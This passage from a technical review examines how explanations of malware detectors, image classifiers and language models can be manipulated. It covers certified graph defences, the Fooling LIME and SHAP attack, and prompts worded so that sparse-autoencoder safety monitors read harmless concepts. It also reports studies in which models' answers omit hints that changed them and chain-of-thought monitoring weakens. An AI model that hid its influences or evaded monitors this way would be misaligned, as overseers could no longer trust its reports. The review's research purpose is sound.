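New malware may also have no unedited original, so a certificate for the submitted file means only that small changes to that file wouldn't have changed the explanation much. If the attacker included a misleading routine from the start and the explainer marks it, the certificate guarantees only that a misleading explanation is stable.

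### Certificates that allow added nodes

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) describes a vote that allows for an attacker who can add or delete nodes and edges and change features. In the version best suited to added nodes, the hash function assigns each node, together with all its outgoing edges, to one subgraph. An added node can then change only one vote, however many edges it has. The nine unlinked blocks that made the toy program look harmless would count as nine changes, fewer than the 14 that a vote of 60 to 30 can withstand.

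Another version divides the edges instead and counts only changed edges. Its proof works only if an unlinked node can't influence other nodes. This is true of message passing but not of pooling, because adding unlinked nodes changes an average over all nodes. Adding the nine blocks would count as zero changes, even though it reverses the toy detector's verdict. The guarantee therefore seems to fail for detectors that average this way, unless the subgraphs leave out unlinked nodes.

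One of Li and Wang's tests resembles malware detection. They used graphs of C and C++ functions from Big-Vul, a collection of security flaws, with an average of 35.5 nodes and 117 edges. With 30 subgraphs, the vote was 69% accurate, compared with 70% for the undefended network, and testing took 65 seconds instead of 2.3. They report that the version that divides edges tolerates up to 24 changed edges. A vote among 30 subgraphs can tolerate at most 15 changed edges, so this result must come from a vote among more subgraphs, which would be slower.

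AGNNCert certifies the verdict but not the explanation. Adding XGNNCert's vote on edges to AGNNCert wouldn't be simple, because XGNNCert fills in every possible edge between the existing nodes, and each new node would add possible edges to most of the hybrid subgraphs.

Both defences also identify nodes by number. If a detector numbers functions by their order in the file, an attacker could insert one near the beginning and shift the numbers of all those after it. The hash function would then assign most edges to new groups, so one added function could change nearly every vote. Li, Pang and colleagues found that XGNNCert's accuracy on benzene molecules hardly changed under five random numberings, but the explanations themselves may still have differed.

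*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends certified voting to attacks on training data. It trains separate classifiers on different parts of the training graphs, so poisoned data can affect only some of the votes. This guarantee also covers only the verdict, not the explanation.

### Certified malware detectors

Most published certified malware detectors use bytes or lists of features. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Windows programs that uses 2,381 features in groups of about 50. To classify a file, it makes 50 copies, sets a random fifth of the groups to zero in each, adds noise to some of the other features and takes a majority vote.

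The guarantee is probabilistic because the 50 copies are only a sample of all possible copies. If all 50 get the same label, a standard 95% interval implies only that at least 93% of all possible copies would get that label. An edit to one group of features appears in about 80% of the copies, whereas a changed edge in XGNNCert can affect only one vote. The guarantee applies to changes in the features, so a defender still has to work out which edits to a real program it covers.

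Giri and colleagues list three earlier certified malware detectors, two that use a file's raw bytes and one that uses features of PDF files. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* instead builds robustness into the model's architecture. It shows that every robust detector can be broken down into a particular structure. Its framework, ERDALT, uses this structure to train more robust detectors, even on features that are easy to manipulate. All these guarantees concern the verdict, so a detector could keep its verdict under every permitted edit while its explanation changed completely.

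### Combining explainers and checking the program

Comparing several explainers is an unreliable way to detect manipulated explanations. Explainers often disagree without an attack, so a defender who treats disagreement as a warning will get many false alarms. The comparison can also miss attacks, because edits aimed at one explainer can mislead others too.

Combining explanations is more useful against an explainer's own randomness than against an attacker's edits. Averaging many runs of GNNExplainer should give a steadier ranking than a single run. But if an edit has changed how the classifier processes the graph, every faithful explainer will reflect the change, and averaging won't remove it.

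Analysts can also check an explanation directly. Each check answers a different question:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the explainer again on the same file | Changes due to the explainer's randomness | A wrong explanation that is the same every time |
| Remove the marked part from the graph and classify the rest | Whether the verdict depends on that part | A faithful explanation, if other evidence preserves the verdict |
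| Read the marked code | Marked code that does no harm | Harmful code that the explainer left out |
| Run the program in an isolated machine | Harmful behavior from any part of the program | Behavior that the malware hides under observation |

These checks can be combined. In the earlier example with parts A and B, the explainer marked only B, a harmless routine that outweighed the encrypting code in A. An analyst who reads B and finds nothing harmful can delete it from the graph and ask for a new explanation. The verdict is still "malware", and the explainer now marks A. The reduced graph doesn't have to represent a working program, but deleting too much makes the classifier's output unreliable.

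No one seems to have measured how often such checks expose a manipulated explanation of malware, or how long they take. The attacker can make the checks slower by adding more decoys. If ten routines like B each outweighed the encrypting code, the analyst might have to read and delete all ten before the explainer marked A.

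## Do the same problems appear in image and language models?

Researchers attacked explanations of image classifiers several years before they attacked those of GNNs. Since 2025, they have found instability in tools that identify concepts inside language models. Language models can also write out their own reasoning, which creates a problem that a malware detector with a separate explainer doesn't have.

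### Moving the highlighted pixels

The usual explanation of an image classifier is an attribution map, which scores each pixel by its importance to the label. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for changes too faint for a person to notice that would change the map but not the label. They used 512 correctly classified photographs and three explanation methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. One version of the attack lowered the importance of the top-ranked pixels, another moved the map's center as far as it could, and a third increased the importance of a chosen region. For a photograph of a truck, the third version moved the focus of the maps to a cloud above the truck, but the classifier's label was still "trailer truck".

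The first two versions did far more damage than random noise of the same strength. But with noise alone, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, even though the general shape of the maps hardly changed. A person would have seen much the same map, so counting shared pixels exaggerates the damage, as counting shared edges did in the toy program. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the distance the map's center moved was a better guide to what a viewer notices.

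In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can choose the new explanation map in advance. They made the map for a photograph of a dog match the map for a photograph of a cat, and made another map spell out a sentence announcing the manipulation. The attack worked on all six explainers they tried, with 100 images for each. No label changed, and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

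These edits give clearer evidence than GXAttack's edits that an explanation can change completely while the output stays almost the same. However, the attacker again had full knowledge of the network.

### Why a small step can turn an explanation around

If $S$ is the score of the predicted class, the simplest attribution map is its gradient, $\nabla S$. After a small change $\delta$ to the image, Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change in the map as

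$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how quickly the gradient changes. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so no edit can alter the map. Deep networks bend a great deal, and an image has so many pixels that many tiny changes can add up.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All the images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who wants to keep the score moves along the surface, and the gradient turns as the surface curves. They prove that

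$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p,q)$$

Here $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d(p,q)$ is the distance between two inputs measured along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature nearby. With only two pixels, the surface is a curve, which could be a circle. A step of 0.5 along the circle turns the gradient by about 3 degrees if the radius is 10, but by 57 degrees if the radius is 0.5.

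Many networks use a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives their surfaces sharp kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore compute the explanation from a copy of the network with a smoother function. This recovered the original maps for every explainer they tested, and the smoothed explanations were also harder to manipulate when the attacker targeted them directly. However, the explanation then describes a slightly different network from the one that produced the label, so it may be more stable but less faithful.

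According to the curvature argument, the network is responsible for much of the problem. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity both before and after the edit. Similarly, the explanation of the malware detector that switched from part A to part B was faithful both times.

The argument applies less directly to program graphs. Adding an edge isn't a small step, so the curvature around the original graph is a poor guide to its effect. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested that converting inputs to discrete values might help defend against such attacks. Graphs are already discrete, yet changing a few edges displaced much of their explanations.

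### When the adversary owns the model

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, studied an adversary who leaves the input alone. The owner of a biased model wants to use it for decisions such as bail or credit, and a regulator will inspect it with LIME or SHAP before approving it. Many of the artificial records that these explainers create by changing a person's features look unlike real ones, so the owner can train a second classifier to tell the two apart. The combined model is then

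$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the biased classifier and $\psi$ is a harmless one. Real people get biased decisions, while the explainer mostly sees the harmless classifier.

In the experiments, $f$ used only race or gender, so the correct explanation was known. The table shows how often the attack removed that feature from first place in the explanation when $\psi$ used a single harmless feature. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP made the same decision as $f$ on real records.

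| Dataset | Hidden feature | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decision as $f$ (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built to fool LIME always gave the same output as $f$, so LIME's explanations were clearly wrong. The evidence against SHAP is weaker. On Communities and Crime, the version built to fool SHAP differed from $f$ on a quarter of the real records, which can happen only if it misclassified them as artificial and used $\psi$. The harmless feature did determine the decision for those records, so a faithful explanation should name it.

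This attack exploits the same kind of unrealistic input that makes deletion tests on graphs unreliable. A malware author can't carry it out, but a dishonest vendor could. The same is true of the backdoor that Noppel and colleagues planted in an Android malware classifier.

### Reading concepts inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents them internally as long lists of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret because each number takes part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, trained afterwards, that rewrites the activations $h$ as a much longer list $z$ in which almost every entry is zero:

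$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\phi$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ resemble $h$. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, which another language model usually labels by summarizing the texts that activate it. An analyst then takes the labels of the active features to be the concepts the model is representing. Like PGExplainer, the autoencoder is a trained explainer separate from the model it explains.

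In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how far an attacker with white-box knowledge can alter these readings by replacing or adding one token. They used two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B, with texts that included harmful requests, news headlines and film reviews. They compared the most active features before and after the edit, averaging over all positions in the text.

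On harmful requests to the larger Gemma model, the edited text shared only about 20% to 30% of its top features with the original. The attack could also nearly double the overlap with an unrelated, harmless text. As a baseline, another language model replaced one word with a synonym, and about 69% of the features stayed. Ordinary rewording therefore changes some features, but a token chosen by the attack changes many more.

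Li, Srinivas and colleagues checked whether the language model itself had changed by training linear probes, simple classifiers that use the model's activations to detect one broad property of a text, such as whether a prompt is harmful. The attack raised the probes' miss rates by at most 4.5 percentage points. This suggests that the autoencoder was more fragile than the model. The attacks on graph explainers didn't show that the explainers were more fragile than the detectors.

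The separation isn't complete. A probe for one broad property can keep working while many finer details change, and the attack didn't require the model's output to stay the same. When the researchers asked the models to summarize the original and edited texts, the summaries sometimes differed, although they rarely mentioned the new token. The harmful requests were only 10 to 20 tokens long, so changing one token was a fairly large edit.

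### Rewording without an attacker

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses ordinary rewording to test sparse autoencoders and transcoders on five families of models. Transcoders imitate one part of a model's computation instead of reconstructing its activations, as sparse autoencoders do. In the paper's illustration, a sentence about growing a pathogen activates features for biological "culture". After a small change of wording, the dominant features concern workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request pass.

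The table shows the Jaccard index of the 20 strongest features, the number that both versions share divided by the number that appear in either. An index of 0.54 means about 14 of the 20 stayed in the top 20. The figures are averages over the layers of each model.

| Model | Explainer | One word replaced | All earlier content words replaced | Sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
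| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Neither type of explainer is consistently more stable. Ladner and Althoff emphasize that overlap can fall by 95%, but that figure comes from the worst layer of GPT-2. They also report that replacing a single word changed the model's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. In those cases at least, the change in features may have been justified.

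They then tried to guarantee that the explainer imitates the model closely for every combination of synonyms in a sentence. Because the model turns words into lists of numbers, they could enclose all the synonyms in a continuous region and bound the largest error within it. Retraining GPT-2's autoencoder to account for this bound reduced the guaranteed maximum error by about 90%. But they could still prove stability for only two or three of the top 20 features. XGNNCert has the opposite limitation, since it certifies that part of an explanation is stable without showing that the explanation is faithful.

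Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, traced some of the instability to a cutoff. Their autoencoders for GPT-2 keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features, just as a graph explainer reports its top $k$ edges. For each feature, they measured the probability that it stays active when someone paraphrases the text:

$$S_i = P\big(\text{feature } i \text{ is active on the paraphrase} \mid \text{it is active on the original}\big)$$

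For rare features, those active in 0.5% to 5% of cases, this probability fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128. A larger $k$ improved reconstruction accuracy, the usual measure of quality, but made the explanations less stable because more features had nearly equal scores around the cutoff. After a paraphrase, 94% of the active features closest to the cutoff disappeared, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

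Features active at least half the time were much more stable, with probabilities above 0.95 in a related comparison. Losing rare features is a problem for safety monitoring, because an auditor is probably looking for something rare. But some rare features may represent particular words, and these should disappear when a paraphrase removes those words. When the autoencoder was trained to keep a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors in the paraphrase, the probability for rare features rose by almost nine percentage points, with little loss of accuracy.

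### Reasoning that the model writes itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like an explanation, but the model itself writes it, not a separate explainer. The same training shapes both the reasoning and the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether the written reasoning of 12 openly available models mentions what changed their answers. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a suggestion from the user or information hidden in the question's metadata. If the hint changed the answer, a faithful account should mention it. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of such cases. Young cites an earlier study that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

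Unlike in most tests of explainers, researchers using this design know that the hint made a difference. But the design checks only one influence, and reasoning that mentions the hint may still be unfaithful in other ways. The scores also depend on how researchers judge whether the text admits the influence. According to Young, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

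A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models recognizing the hint's influence and suppressing any mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning behind it. Either way, a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

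Written reasoning can still be useful, because the model reads it while working out the answer. In earlier experiments that Young reviews, researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the effect on the answers varied greatly between tasks. Training can also affect how well people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behavior, can increase the model's control over what its reasoning contains. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

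### How these cases differ from malware

The table compares the systems when nobody has tampered with the model.

| System and explanation | Who controls the input | What an edit must preserve | What someone can check independently | Can the model shape the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detector with a separate explainer | The malware author | A working, harmful program | What the program does | No |
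| Image classifier with an attribution map | Whoever supplies the image | What a person sees | What the image shows | No |
| Language model with a sparse autoencoder | The user and the writers of any documents it reads | The meaning of the text | What the text means and how the model responds | Not directly |
| Language model's written reasoning | The same people | The same meaning | Whether a planted hint changed the answer | Yes |

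Control of the input matters most when the person who has it wants to mislead the reader of the explanation, as a malware author always does. Most people who use a language model have no such aim, but Li, Srinivas and colleagues describe a malicious user who words a prompt so that a monitor based on an autoencoder detects harmless concepts. That user is in much the same position as the malware author, though the developer may add its own instructions to the prompt.

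An attacker can edit text more freely than code, because a sentence usually keeps its meaning when a word is replaced with a synonym, and often when one is misspelled. The attacker can also check the result by reading it. Changing one token at random may still alter the meaning, so the paraphrase experiments are closer to realistic use than the strongest one-token attack.

Looking at a photograph can confirm that it shows a dog but not what the classifier based its answer on, just as running a program doesn't explain a malware detector's verdict. For language models, researchers have even less to check a concept reading against, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts behind an activation. Researchers get firm answers mainly by planting a known cause themselves, as Young did with hints and Slack and colleagues did with race.

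The largest difference is whether the model can shape its own explanation. A graph-based malware detector doesn't shape GNNExplainer's mask unless someone trains it to mislead the explainer. Self-explainable GNNs are closer to language models that write out their reasoning, because ordinary training can teach them to give correct answers with irrelevant explanations, as in the example of the green and violet nodes. A language model's explanation is far less constrained, since it can be any text.

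### Which lessons carry over

Studies of all these systems need a baseline, because explanations also change without an attack. Random noise changed which pixels ranked as important, random edits did the same for edges in molecules, and synonyms changed the features of language models. A study that reports only the change after an attack therefore overstates what the attacker achieved. All these systems also have near-ties around the cutoff, so any method that reports a fixed number of top items needs a check on how close the next items came.

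Researchers also have to test the model separately from its explainer, because a changed explanation could come from either. The probes used by Li, Srinivas and colleagues are one way to do this. A similar test could show whether a malware detector's internal representation stays intact when an edit shifts the explanation.

Numerical results from image and language models can't be applied directly to malware detectors, because tokens, pixels and edges are different units and the share of each that an attacker may change varies from study to study. For example, an overlap of 25% between a language model's features can't be used to predict how many blocks a malware explainer would still mark correctly. The defences are also hard to transfer, because smoothing relies on small continuous changes to the input, and enclosing all the synonyms of a word has no obvious equivalent for functions that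 an attacker can add freely.

Results about language models' written reasoning are little help in judging the explainers of malware detectors, which don't depend on self-reports from the detector. The malware analyst's most useful check, running the file in isolation, only partly works for language models. Developers can test a model in a simulated setting, but it may behave differently elsewhere, as some malware does.
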